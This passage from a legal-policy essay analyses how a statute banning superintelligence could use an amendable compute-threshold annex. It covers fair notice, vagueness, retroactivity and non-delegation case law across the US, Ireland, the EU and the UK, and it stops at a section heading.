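Slow removal can also undermine the list itself. Nearly all US states now allow some medical use of cannabis, and since 2015 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with their medical programmes. Cannabis possession is still a federal crime, but much of the country ignores the ban. An AI annex full of entries that nobody takes seriously could weaken respect for the few that matter.

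### Ways to let a list shrink

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This works well for emergency measures, because officials who want to keep one must defend it again. It would be reckless for the main compute limit, because dangerous training would become legal by default if a deadlocked commission missed the renewal date.

Compulsory review is safer for permanent entries because they stay in force while the commission considers them. Reviews do sometimes shorten lists. The periodic review of select agents led officials to remove five in 2024. But a duty to review needs somebody to enforce it. Congress strengthened citizens' right to sue the energy department over missed deadlines, and a superintelligence law could give outsiders a similar right.

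A petition to delist lets people hurt by a restriction start the process of removing it. In the United States, anyone may ask an agency to repeal a rule, but the Second Circuit pointed out that the energy department could not use such a petition to weaken an appliance standard. So the right to petition helps only if the law permits relaxation. The commission should also have to answer petitions by a deadline and give reasons, or it could ignore them.

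Petitioners would face a harder problem with AI, because the ban stops them from training the models they would need to test. A commission that demands proof of safety could therefore make its limit permanent without intending to. It should state what evidence it would accept, even if that evidence does not exist yet.

### An asymmetric clause for the invented statute

The following clause would add all three kinds of asymmetry to the invented statute, for a commission of eleven. Its numbers are arbitrary.

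> **Clause 3A.** (1) A change to the annex is a tightening if it makes nothing lawful that was unlawful before. Any other change is a relaxation. (2) Six members may tighten the annex if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it permits a system covered by clause 1. The tightening lapses twelve months after publication unless eight members confirm it. (3) Eight members may relax the annex if they publish evidence that the change will not permit such a system. This paragraph applies to every figure from the day it is published, except where a tightening lapses under paragraph (2). (4) Despite paragraph (3), six members may exempt a narrow class of systems that a tightening covered by mistake, if tests show that systems of that class cannot do what clause 1 forbids. The exemption lasts twelve months, and renewing it requires eight members.

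Suppose the commission learns of a new training method and votes six to five to halve the compute figure to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the six is unsure but votes yes because the change will lapse if the method proves harmless. She might well have voted no if undoing the change had required eight votes.

The lower figure also covers a weather-forecasting model that used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the model was trained only on atmospheric measurements and can produce only forecasts. Six members can exempt models of that kind while the lower figure still applies to all other models. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar mistake over security software took four years to correct because every member had to agree.

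Companies would also put the most pressure on the exception. A developer of general-purpose models might ask for an exemption for "scientific assistants", a class broad enough to include almost anything. The requirement for tests helps, because an assistant that can write and run programs would have trouble showing that it cannot break into networks. If the commission is still too generous, the exemption ends after a year unless two more members support it.

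## Fair notice when a changing list defines a crime

Under clause 3A, a commission can halve a compute figure by a vote of six to five, so the same training run may be lawful in March and criminal in July. Criminal law can work this way only if it gives fair notice, which involves four ideas that are easy to confuse.

Suppose the police arrest an engineer for training an AI model. Under the principle of legality, a court can convict her only if some law made her conduct a crime. That law might still be too vague, for example if it banned "excessively powerful" models and nobody could tell which those were. European courts usually speak of foreseeability, meaning whether she could have worked out, with a lawyer's help if necessary, that she would be liable. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, prosecutors can't use even a clear ban against her if it took effect after she finished training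 the model.

An annex can resolve vagueness in a statute. A company that reads only clause 1 of the invented statute has to guess how long a government must be out of action before a system has "prevented" it from functioning. With the annex, the company can quickly compare its planned compute with the threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. But it also has to read the two texts together, know which version of the annex applies on each day, and react to changes that may come during a training run.

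### Vagueness and knowledge in American law

American standards on vagueness would matter for the Sanders-Casar bill, which would impose up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The leading modern case on vagueness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The federal law at issue raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of 10 years to between 15 years and life if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received 15 years partly because he had once been convicted of possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

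The court struck down that clause of the definition. A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Judges applying the clause had to ignore what the offender had done, imagine an "ordinary" case of the crime, and decide whether the imagined case was risky enough. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, some justices pictured a homeowner chasing the burglar into a violent fight, while others pictured the homeowner shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The court had ruled on the clause four times since 2007 without finding a test that lasted, and it treated those failures as evidence that the clause was too vague.

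But the U.S. Supreme Court also said that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's real conduct. Clause 1 falls between the two. It concerns a real system that experts can examine, but a court would have to imagine the system fighting the army, since nobody can let that happen. Test results from the annex would give the court a firmer basis for its decision, so a general ban with an annex should survive a vagueness challenge more easily than the same ban alone.

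Congress could not save a vague ban by pointing to a system it clearly covered, such as one that had already disabled the Pentagon. The justices in the majority rejected that argument, citing an old law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices. That law was too vague even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have broken it.

A badly chosen list can even make general words harder to understand. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, thought that "shades of red" was clear alone but became confusing after a list of examples that included navy blue. An illustrative annex could do the same to clause 1 if it listed a very large training run next to a program for writing persuasive advertisements. The commission would need to explain what its examples have in common.

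Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge also helps make a criminal law fair. Stephen McFadden, the defendant in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), sold "bath salts", drugs with effects like those of cocaine. Prosecutors charged him under the Analogue Act, under which an unlisted drug can count as a listed one if it is similar enough. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could prove the necessary knowledge by showing either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

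If American courts read an AI annex in the same way, an engineer who thought her run had used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when it had really used 2 × 10²⁷, would lack the necessary knowledge. A colleague who knew the true figure but had missed last month's change to the annex would probably be guilty, because ignorance of the law is typically no defence. A knowledge requirement therefore protects people who are mistaken about their model much better than people who missed a change to the annex. It also cannot fix a threshold that is too unclear. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such requirements ease concerns about vagueness, but said that the stricter knowledge test McFadden wanted would not have helped if "substantially similar" was itself too uncertain.

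### References to other rules in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 7 of the ECHR*, forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not criminal when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. JUSTICE's *Article 7* notes that governments cannot derogate from it, so even a government that considered superintelligence a national emergency would have to obey it. The article makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by civilised nations. That exception was meant for crimes such as those of the Second World War, and it is hard to see how a prosecutor could apply it to a training run.

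The wording does not have to be simple. In a submission to the European Court of Human Rights, the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2025) restated the test that a person must be able to learn from the provision, if need be with the help of court rulings and legal advice, what will make them liable and what penalty they face. This suits a technical annex reasonably well because AI companies can afford lawyers and engineers, though a student who modifies a downloaded model usually can't.

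In May 2020 the European Court of Human Rights considered criminal offences defined partly by rules in other laws. Armenia was prosecuting its former president, Robert Kocharyan, for overthrowing the constitutional order during the violent suppression of protests in 2008. The offence was defined partly by reference to articles of the constitution, and Armenia's Constitutional Court asked the European Court whether that was precise enough. According to Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020), the judges accepted the technique, which many European countries use, as long as the criminal provision and the rule it refers to together let people foresee what could make them liable.

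The judges added that the most effective way to achieve this is for the criminal provision to refer explicitly to the other rule and to set out the elements of the offence itself. The other rule may not extend the crime beyond that provision. Clause 1 sets out what is forbidden, and the annex stays within it if it only helps to identify systems that can defeat human authorities. But if exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for a conviction even when the model is harmless, the annex has extended the crime, and the legislature should have made exceeding that figure a separate offence.

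Strasbourg Observers found the opinion ambiguous because "most effective way" implies that other ways are acceptable, and the judges did not describe them. The judges left national courts to decide whether liability was foreseeable in each case. The Armenian offence also differs from an AI annex because it referred to something more abstract than itself, while an annex should be more precise than the ban.

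### Vegetables and beef

Two disputes over food labels show how differently national courts can treat references to changing rules. In November 2000 an English inspector found the supermarket chain Asda selling produce that broke European marketing standards. An act of 1964 had made it an offence to break grading rules, and the European rules had since changed. The Divisional Court ruled for Asda in 2002. It wanted clear words in domestic law before anyone could be convicted under rules made or amended later, according to LCCSA's *Department for the Environment, Food & Rural Affairs v ASDA Stores Ltd* (2002), a case note from a London solicitors' association.

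The government responded with *The Horticultural Produce (Community Grading Rules) (England and Wales) Regulations 2003* (2003), which listed the European rules in a schedule. Later that year the House of Lords reversed the decision. According to LCCSA's *Department for the Environment, Food & Rural Affairs v ASDA Stores Ltd* (2003), the Lords held that there is no presumption against covering future changes, and that the offence applied to the standards in force "for the time being".

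English law can therefore accept a crime whose content changes with a list. But Balchin reported in The Grocer, a trade magazine, that Asda eventually paid a £1,000 fine and £6,000 in costs for such things as damaged lettuces and unlabelled lemons. A precedent from such a minor case should be applied cautiously to a crime that carries life imprisonment. The rules Asda broke also came from published European law that large grocers followed every day, whereas hardly any developer has experience of a superintelligence annex.

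Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was much stricter about beef in 2016. A German act threatened up to a year in prison for breaches of European beef-labelling rules, but only for those breaches that a ministry chose to name in a regulation. A butcher who read the act could not tell which breaches were crimes, and the ministry could change the answer. The court struck the provision down because the constitution requires parliament itself to decide what is punishable. A German version of the invented statute would have to describe the forbidden conduct in the act and leave the commission to specify the details. (How much a legislature may leave to others is a separate question from notice, although the German court dealt with both together.)

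### When the annex tightens during a run

Suppose a company trains a model for 150 days under the invented statute, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The run will take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under the limit of 10²⁷. On day 20 the commission publishes a new limit of 5 × 10²⁶, to take effect on day 110. By then the run will have used

110 × (6 × 10²⁴) = 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

so the model will be over the new limit on the day it arrives.

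Article 7 protects everything the company did before day 110, because none of it broke the limit then in force, but it does not protect training on day 111. By then the company has had 90 days' warning, and it chooses each day to keep training. A court could reasonably convict it for continuing, but would have to be careful not to sentence it for the earlier operations. The statute should make this explicit, because a limit on cumulative compute otherwise counts lawful and unlawful operations in one total.

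If the company stops on day 110, it still has a partly trained model. A new law can forbid keeping or running such a model from then on without being retroactive, just as a country can ban a weapon that people bought legally. The law should first give owners a chance to hand in or delete the model. The invented statute forbids only developing a system, so it doesn't cover keeping or running one.

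ControlAI's draft of the UK bill is clearer about this. It makes deploying or operating superintelligence a separate offence, which depends on the definition in section 3, not on the Home Secretary's lists. Adding a skill to the lists would not make an existing model illegal to run, but deliberately training the model to get better at that skill would be an offence from the day the addition took effect. Each day an offence continues counts as a new offence, and the court could add a daily fine for a company of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of £7.3 billion, that is up to £1 million a day.

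### When the annex relaxes before trial

Suppose instead that a company uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over the limit, and that the commission raises the limit to 2 × 10²⁷ before the case comes to court. The starting point is *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)*, in which the Strasbourg court held in 2009 that if the criminal law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. Italian courts had sentenced Franco Scoppola to life for murder, although a law in force during part of the proceedings would have limited his sentence to 30 years.

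In the Armenian opinion, the judges said national courts must work out what each version would mean for the particular defendant and, according to the American Society of International Law's summary, apply the more lenient one. The judges had also treated the referenced rule as part of the definition of the offence. A relaxed annex would therefore count as a more lenient criminal law, and the company would probably go free.

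Letting a company benefit from a limit raised before its last appeal is fair if the old limit was a mistake. It is much less fair if the limit was right at the time and the commission relaxed it only because somebody has since invented a good safeguard, since the company took a real risk without it. Companies might also break a limit in the hope that the commission will raise it in time, and the rule would reward those that could drag out the proceedings longest.

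Clause 3A makes the problem worse because an emergency tightening lapses after twelve months unless eight members confirm it. If the tightening lapsed, a company charged in month eight could benefit by delaying its trial until month thirteen. Germany's criminal code makes an exception for temporary laws, which still apply after they expire to acts committed while they were in force. The invented statute could copy this exception, and the commission could state with each relaxation whether the old figure had been wrong or circumstances had changed. It is uncertain whether the European Court of Human Rights would accept such an exception for a serious crime, so prosecutors should not count on it.

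### How much notice the UK bill gives

In some respects ControlAI's draft gives developers decent notice. The act itself would define the four compulsory skills, and the test for a material improvement depends on the evidence reasonably available at the time, which guards against judging developers in hindsight. A developer can also ask a specialist in advance whether an improvement would count, much as people are expected to consult lawyers under Article 7.

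In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that the broad crime of encouraging or assisting offences while believing that one or more of them would be committed was not too vague for Article 7, according to LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011). English judges would probably take a similar view of "facilitating" the development of superintelligence.

The list of skills is the weak point. The Home Secretary can add only capabilities whose growth is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence, but almost any useful ability might fit that description, including long-term planning or programming. Defenders of the bill can argue that this test sets an outer boundary in the act, so that the regulations only add detail to what Parliament has already forbidden. But if a developer can't tell from the act alone whether improving a model's planning can lead to a life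 sentence, then in practice the regulations determine how far the crime extends. The Strasbourg judges advised against exactly that, and the German court would probably have struck it down.

The test thresholds are the most precise part of the regulations, but they don't give developers firm protection either, because they count only as evidence.

Oddly, the much less definite offence of facilitating superintelligence carries a life sentence, while breaking the prescribed precautions, which developers can read in advance, carries only a fine. To use the available defence, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. A careful engineer who knew there was a small risk and accepted it would fail the second condition.

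Some of the May draft's faults are simple cross-referencing errors. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking the precautions but cites "section 13(7)", which covers review of the minister's assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Section 18 applies life imprisonment to an offence under "section 14(1)", although section 14 has no subsections. A judge would probably see what the drafters meant, but people should be able to tell from the text whether a crime carries a life sentence, without relying on a judge to read it generously.

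Timing is another difficulty because the act would start three months after royal assent, but the minister would have six months to set up the scheme that protects people who report accidental results. For up to three months, an honest developer could therefore be prosecuted without that protection. The draft also sets no minimum period between publishing new regulations and enforcing them.

A British court would probably accept the bill in clear cases, such as a company that openly trains a model to take over military networks. Convicting a company whose programming assistant had become unexpectedly good at hacking would be much harder to reconcile with Article 7, especially if the assistant scored below the published thresholds.

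### What better notice would cost

Under a safe harbour, nobody who stays within the published figures and carries out the required tests could be prosecuted. This would give developers certainty, but the law could not punish the company in the earlier example, whose model scored 45 and could still shut down police communications. Companies would also have a strong reason to aim for 49 points. A better version would protect what a developer did in good faith, but the protection would end as soon as the developer learned, or the commission told it, that the system was dangerous. The bill's self-reporting scheme partly does this for accidental results, provided that the developer took prescribed measures beforehand.

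With an advance ruling, a company would describe its planned run and get a binding answer from the commission before starting. ControlAI's draft has no such procedure, though one would suit a field with few very large runs. Rulings would take up scarce experts' time, and a small developer might wait months for an answer about a harmless project. The commission would also sometimes approve a run that turned out badly. The ruling should therefore bind only prosecutors, and only for the run as described, so that the commission could still stop the work if the model developed unexpected abilities.

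Delaying when a new figure takes effect gives everyone time to read it, but also time to get round it. In the 150-day example, the company could rent about 44% more chips on day 20 and finish its run before the new limit took effect on day 110. The legislature could avoid much of this by delaying only the punishment, because fair notice restricts a state's power to punish much more than its power to stop something dangerous. The commission could order companies over the new figure to stop at once, and the figure could become part of the criminal law 90 days later.

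The emergency direction in the UK draft is already an instrument of this kind. It must name the activity, the grounds and the period. Someone who disobeys it faces up to two years in prison, and would have difficulty claiming not to have known the rule. But the government can issue a direction only to developers it has found.

The last remedy is to reserve prison for breaches of the published annex and enforce the general ban with orders, seizures and fines. This gives the clearest notice of the four remedies but weakens the ban the most, because someone who deliberately built a system to overthrow the government could avoid prison by keeping it under the annex's thresholds. The legislature could keep a prison sentence for anyone who breaks the general ban knowing that the system meets clause 1, whatever its score. Few defendants could call that unfair, though prosecutors would struggle to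 prove that knowledge.

Letting the annex alone define the crime would also face the German objection, since the commission would then decide who goes to prison. The legislature could address this by setting a range in the statute, for example 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and letting the commission move the limit only within it. A developer who stayed below 10²⁵ would never break the compute limit and would not need to follow every revision, while one who went above 10²⁷ would always know that the run was illegal. But the legislature would have to act again if a dangerous system ever needed less compute than the lower figure.

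## How much a legislature may hand over

Non-delegation is the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power a legislature may give to somebody else. It differs from fair notice, which concerns what people can know in advance. If a commission announced a new compute threshold a year ahead and wrote to every developer in the country, developers would have fair notice, but unelected experts would still have decided what counts as a crime. A legislature that bans "excessively powerful" models in its own statute avoids delegating the decision but gives people little notice of what is banned.

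How much power the invented statute hands over depends on its wording. In the text used so far, the legislature defines the danger in clause 1 and the commission supplies the figures. A draft that handed over more would provide only that "no person may develop superintelligence, as the commission defines it in the annex". A country that had joined a treaty might keep clause 1 but apply "the annex as the treaty's technical body amends it from time to time".

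### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may leave a good deal of judgement to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle", meaning it makes clear the general policy the agency must follow and the limits of its power. The test is easy to pass. American courts have upheld powers to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" prices. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without saying when or why he should, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for practically every industry.

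The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful recent case for an annex, because it concerned a standard that Congress had designed to change. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate, but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount and to update the "evolving" level of supported services as technology advanced. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that this let the FCC redefine the programme however it liked.

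Six of the nine justices disagreed. The FCC could support different services over time, but each had to be essential, affordable and already in use by most households. If Congress had promised everyone a landline, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. An annex works in much the same way when the statute defines the danger and the commission updates the figures. The dissenting justices fairly objected that companies paid less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 and nearly 37% by 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. Part of the rise came from a shrinking telephone business, but a compute figure could also change a lot under an unchanged statute.

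Consumers' Research also wanted Congress to be required to set a numerical ceiling whenever it lets an agency raise money. The majority thought this absurd, because Congress could then satisfy the Constitution by authorising any charge up to $5 trillion. The same reasoning shows that a statutory range for the compute figure is a weak safeguard on its own. A range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP would barely constrain the commission, since a single modern AI chip can reach the lower end in about a second. An American court would care more about the factors the statute directs the commission to consider when it picks a figure.

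The guidance Congress must give also grows with the power it delegates. Congress needs to say little when it lets an agency define a type of grain elevator, and more when the agency's decisions affect the whole economy. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says the justices' emphasis on this sliding scale in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) may lead lower courts to develop it further. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that no precedent prevents the court from striking down a statute. That is true, but people have hoped for such a ruling for some time, and the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case opened with the phrase "another bad year for nondelegation".

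### Who may hold the power

A private company helps the FCC calculate the charge, and carriers and groups that receive the subsidies dominate the company's board. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because the company only makes estimates, which the FCC reviews before it sets the rate. In 1936 the court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the others.

This could cause trouble for clause 2, which relies on a score from a named capability evaluation. Private research groups write and revise many of these tests. If a group made its test easier, a model that used to score 45 might score 55, and the group would in effect have changed the criminal law without the commission acting. The annex should therefore name a fixed version of the test, and a new version should apply only if the commission adopts it.

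Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that he worries more about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. Voters cannot hold anyone responsible for such an agency's decisions, so he suggested it might have to get Congress's approval before its rules take effect. Clause 3 would not meet that requirement, because a new figure takes effect unless the legislature rejects it. But Kavanaugh also thinks the limit on delegation matters less in national security and foreign policy, where the president has powers of his own. A superintelligence commission would be independent and would deal with national security, so his opinion could support arguments for or against the delegation. Giving a cabinet member final approval would remove most of his objection but make the figures more political.

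### When the delegated rule is a crime

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a working laboratory in their home for making the drug Euphoria. The DEA had listed the drug as a controlled substance under its emergency power, which required only 30 days' notice, while the ordinary procedure took 6 to 12 months. The Toubys argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an official's decision can send people to prison.

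In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to temporarily add drugs to the schedules of controlled substances. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give stricter guidance when it lets someone else define crimes, because the justices thought this statute was specific enough either way. The attorney general had to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider the drug's pattern of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. To put a drug in the strictest schedule, he also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safe use under medical supervision.

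Clause 2 looks thin by comparison. It requires the commission to keep an annex "for applying clause 1" but gives no criteria for choosing a figure. The legislature could easily add some, such as the capabilities of existing models at a given scale, how quickly training is becoming more efficient, and the uncertainty in both. With these criteria, the clause would probably survive a court challenge even if the court one day requires more guidance for delegations that define crimes.

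The drug statute barred direct court challenges to a temporary listing, but a defendant could still challenge the listing at trial. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the Constitution required this. An AI company charged with exceeding the compute figure should likewise be able to argue that the commission ignored its statutory criteria. Every trial might then reopen the science behind the annex, which would be slow and expensive for prosecutors. Letting companies challenge a new figure within a few weeks of publication would settle many of these disputes earlier, though a developer who entered the field later would still need a way to raise them.

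The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to changing the test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and made knowingly failing to do so punishable by up to ten years in prison. For about half a million people convicted before the law, Congress let the attorney general "specify the applicability" of the requirements. Four justices upheld this by reading the statute narrowly, so that the attorney general had to register everyone as soon as feasible and could decide only how to manage the transition. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch, joined by two others, thought Congress had let the country's chief prosecutor write his own criminal code. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote to uphold the law, but said he would support reconsidering the whole approach if a majority wanted to.

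No Supreme Court majority has adopted Justice Gorsuch's alternative so far, but it is a good way to test whether the statute would survive a stricter future court. He would let Congress leave others to "fill up the details" once it has made the policy decisions. Congress could also make a rule depend on a fact that an official establishes. In the nineteenth century, for example, it made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful if the secretary of war found that the bridge would not obstruct shipping.

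An estimate of how much compute it takes to build a system that can defeat a government is a finding of fact, however uncertain. But Gorsuch would probably say that choosing how far below that estimate to set the limit is a policy decision. The legislature could make that decision by stating the acceptable risk in the statute, for example by telling the commission to choose the highest figure at which the chance of producing a forbidden system is below 1%. Nobody could calculate that chance reliably, but the experts would at least be applying the legislature's judgement about risk rather than their own.

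### Defining a word or merely reading it

Two American rulings of June 2024 show why the superintelligence statute should expressly grant the power to set figures. *Garland v. Cargill* concerned bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency, which had previously treated many such devices as legal, declared them machine guns under an old statute and required owners to destroy them or hand them in. That law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". Six Supreme Court justices held that a rifle with a bump stock does not do this. The agency had no power to change the definition, so its rule was only an interpretation of what Congress had written, and the court rejected that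 interpretation.

Two weeks later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court ended its forty-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the words mean. But the court recognised that Congress sometimes expressly authorises an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but they don't choose the definition themselves.

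Suppose the invented statute had no clause 2, and a regulator announced that any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP "can defeat human authorities". A company could ask a court to interpret clause 1 for itself and would probably win, because a large weather model could exceed that figure without being able to defeat anyone. If the statute instead gave the commission an express power to set a compute limit, and made exceeding it a separate offence, the court would ask whether the commission had followed its criteria. Clause 2 as drafted falls between these cases, because a figure "for applying clause 1" might be binding or only guidance. Adding a sentence that states the legal effect of exceeding the figure would prevent years of litigation.

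### Ireland's two days without drug bans

The Irish constitution gives only parliament the power to make laws for the state. Since a 1980 case about an industrial training levy, Irish courts have asked whether a delegated rule merely gives effect to "principles and policies" in the statute. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1977 listed controlled drugs and let the government add others by order. Stanislav Bederev, charged with possessing a stimulant that the government had added in 2011, argued that the Act gave ministers no principles for choosing which substances to ban.

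On 10 March 2015 the Court of Appeal agreed with him. The ruling removed the controls on more than a hundred substances, including ecstasy and ketamine, because the government had added them all under the same power. Drugs on parliament's original list, such as heroin and cocaine, stayed illegal. Parliament rushed through an emergency law that made possession of the other drugs a crime again from 12 March. In June 2016 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It found enough guidance in the Act's stated aim of preventing the misuse of "dangerous or otherwise harmful drugs" and in the kinds of drugs that parliament had listed itself.

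Two senior courts read the same short statute and reached opposite conclusions, so an Irish drafter would be unwise to rely on a general statement of purpose. The invented statute is in a better position because clause 1 describes the danger in some detail. The bolder draft would probably fail because it leaves the whole meaning of superintelligence to the commission, with neither a description of the harm nor a parliamentary list of examples.

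The two-day gap also matters more for AI than it did for drugs. Nobody could finish a large training run in two days, but a company could publish the weights of a forbidden model in that time, and no later law could recall every copy. The legislature can limit this danger by enacting the initial figures itself, as clause 2 does. If a court then struck down the commission's power to amend them, the original figures would survive, as the original drug list did in Ireland. They might be badly out of date, so the legislature should also re-enact the current annex every few years.

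### Political choices in the EU

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers authorise the European Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. Essential elements must stay in the law itself, which must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the difference in its 2012 judgment in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10). The Council had used a committee procedure to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by the EU's border agency, Frontex. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, detain the people on board and hand them over to a country outside the EU. The court annulled the rules because they required political choices that belonged to the legislature, and because such powers could interfere heavily with fundamental rights. The case arose under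 older rules, but the court's reasoning also applies to Article 290. The court kept the annulled rules in force until lawmakers replaced them, which avoided a gap like the one in Ireland.

A compute threshold is easy to defend as non-essential when it only triggers paperwork, as in the AI Act, but harder to defend when it triggers a ban on development. If lawmakers define the danger and the threshold's purpose, updating the figure probably still counts as a technical matter. Defining superintelligence is clearly a political choice, so a law that left the definition itself to an expert body would almost certainly fail.

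Article 290 also allows delegation only to the European Commission, not to a separate expert body. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about private bodies that ran a scrap metal subsidy scheme, the court allowed the transfer of clearly defined executive powers but not of wide discretion. It relaxed this rule a little in 2014, when it rejected a UK challenge to the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) power to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The court upheld the power because ESMA could act only against specified threats to financial markets or stability, only when national authorities had not dealt with them adequately, and only for limited periods.

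Before that ruling, some lawyers had argued that the EU treaties left no room for agencies to hold such powers. Others still disagree about how far the ruling goes. It would cover an AI agency that orders one company to suspend one dangerous model for three months. Rewriting the annex for everyone involves much more discretion, so it is safer for the experts to propose a figure and the European Commission to adopt it.

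### An annex written abroad

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses that the member states agreed were critical. In 2004 the members allowed the United States critical uses of up to about 35% of its 1991 level, with new production and imports limited to about 30%. They also attached conditions about using existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for breaking those conditions.

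In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the members' decision was a political commitment between governments, not law that an American court could enforce. If it were law, Congress would have given an international body the power to change American rules without a further vote. The judges thought this would raise serious constitutional questions, so they read the statute and the treaty in a way that avoided them. They did not rule that Congress can never delegate this way.

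An American statute that applied a treaty body's annex automatically would therefore be risky. Its defenders could cite the Lacey Act, which makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in breach of foreign law. Appeals courts have upheld that act even though foreign governments can change those laws at any time. But the Lacey Act borrows rules that other countries make for their own territory, while an AI annex would directly govern what Americans do at home.

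The Clean Air Act offers a safer method. If the members of the Montreal Protocol speed up its phase-out schedule, the EPA must issue a regulation that speeds up the American schedule. An AI law could likewise require a domestic official to adopt each new treaty figure within 30 days. That would delay the change a little and allow a hostile administration to stall, but an official accountable in the United States would make the rule.

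European law gives more effect to the decisions of such bodies. In a 1990 case about Turkish workers, the Court of Justice held that decisions of a council set up under an agreement with Turkey were part of EU law, and that people could rely on them in court. Member states would still need their own criminal laws to imprison someone on the basis of such a decision.

The UK has no comparable constitutional limit, because Parliament can delegate almost anything if it says so clearly. Courts check only whether a minister has stayed within the power granted, though they read powers to amend statutes narrowly. ControlAI's bill therefore faces little legal risk on this ground, though it may still have problems with fair notice.

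| Who decides what | United States | Ireland | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature defines the danger and experts set the figures | Very likely valid | Probably valid, more safely with stated criteria | Probably valid if the European Commission adopts the figures | Valid |
| Experts define the danger itself | Doubtful | Probably invalid | Almost certainly invalid | Valid if clearly worded |
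| A treaty body changes the figures automatically | Doubtful; much safer if a domestic official adopts them | Uncertain | Probably valid, but prison needs national law | Valid if clearly worded |

American lawyers would argue most about the draft that lets experts define the danger. Critics would compare it with the statutes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 for delegating too much power, and add that people's liberty is at stake. The government would answer that the Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since then, and that judges can save a loose delegation by reading limits into it, as four justices did for the sex offender register. The government might well win, but it would be strange to take this risk with a ban on superintelligence when a definition like clause 1 would remove most of the risk.

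## How a legislature keeps control after delegating

Even where the constitution lets a legislature delegate the power to set figures, elected members may want a say in each change. Clause 3 of the invented statute lets them reject a new figure within 90 days. Other arrangements give them more or less control and differ mainly in what happens when the legislature does nothing. This matters because legislatures ignore most technical rules.

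Suppose the commission votes to lower the compute figure from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and no elected member takes an interest. The table lists legislative controls from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the legislature can do | Result if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Read the commission's reasons and pass a new law if it objects | The new figure applies |
| Power to annul | Reject the figure within a set time | The new figure applies |
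| Prior approval | Accept or refuse the figure by a simple vote | The old figure stays |
| Enactment | Pass the commission's figure as a law | The old figure stays |
| Recommendation only | Write and pass its own amendment, with or without the advice | The old figure stays |

Under the last arrangement, the experts only advise. They have no power over the figure, and the legislature may not even have to answer them.

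### Why Congress lost its simplest veto

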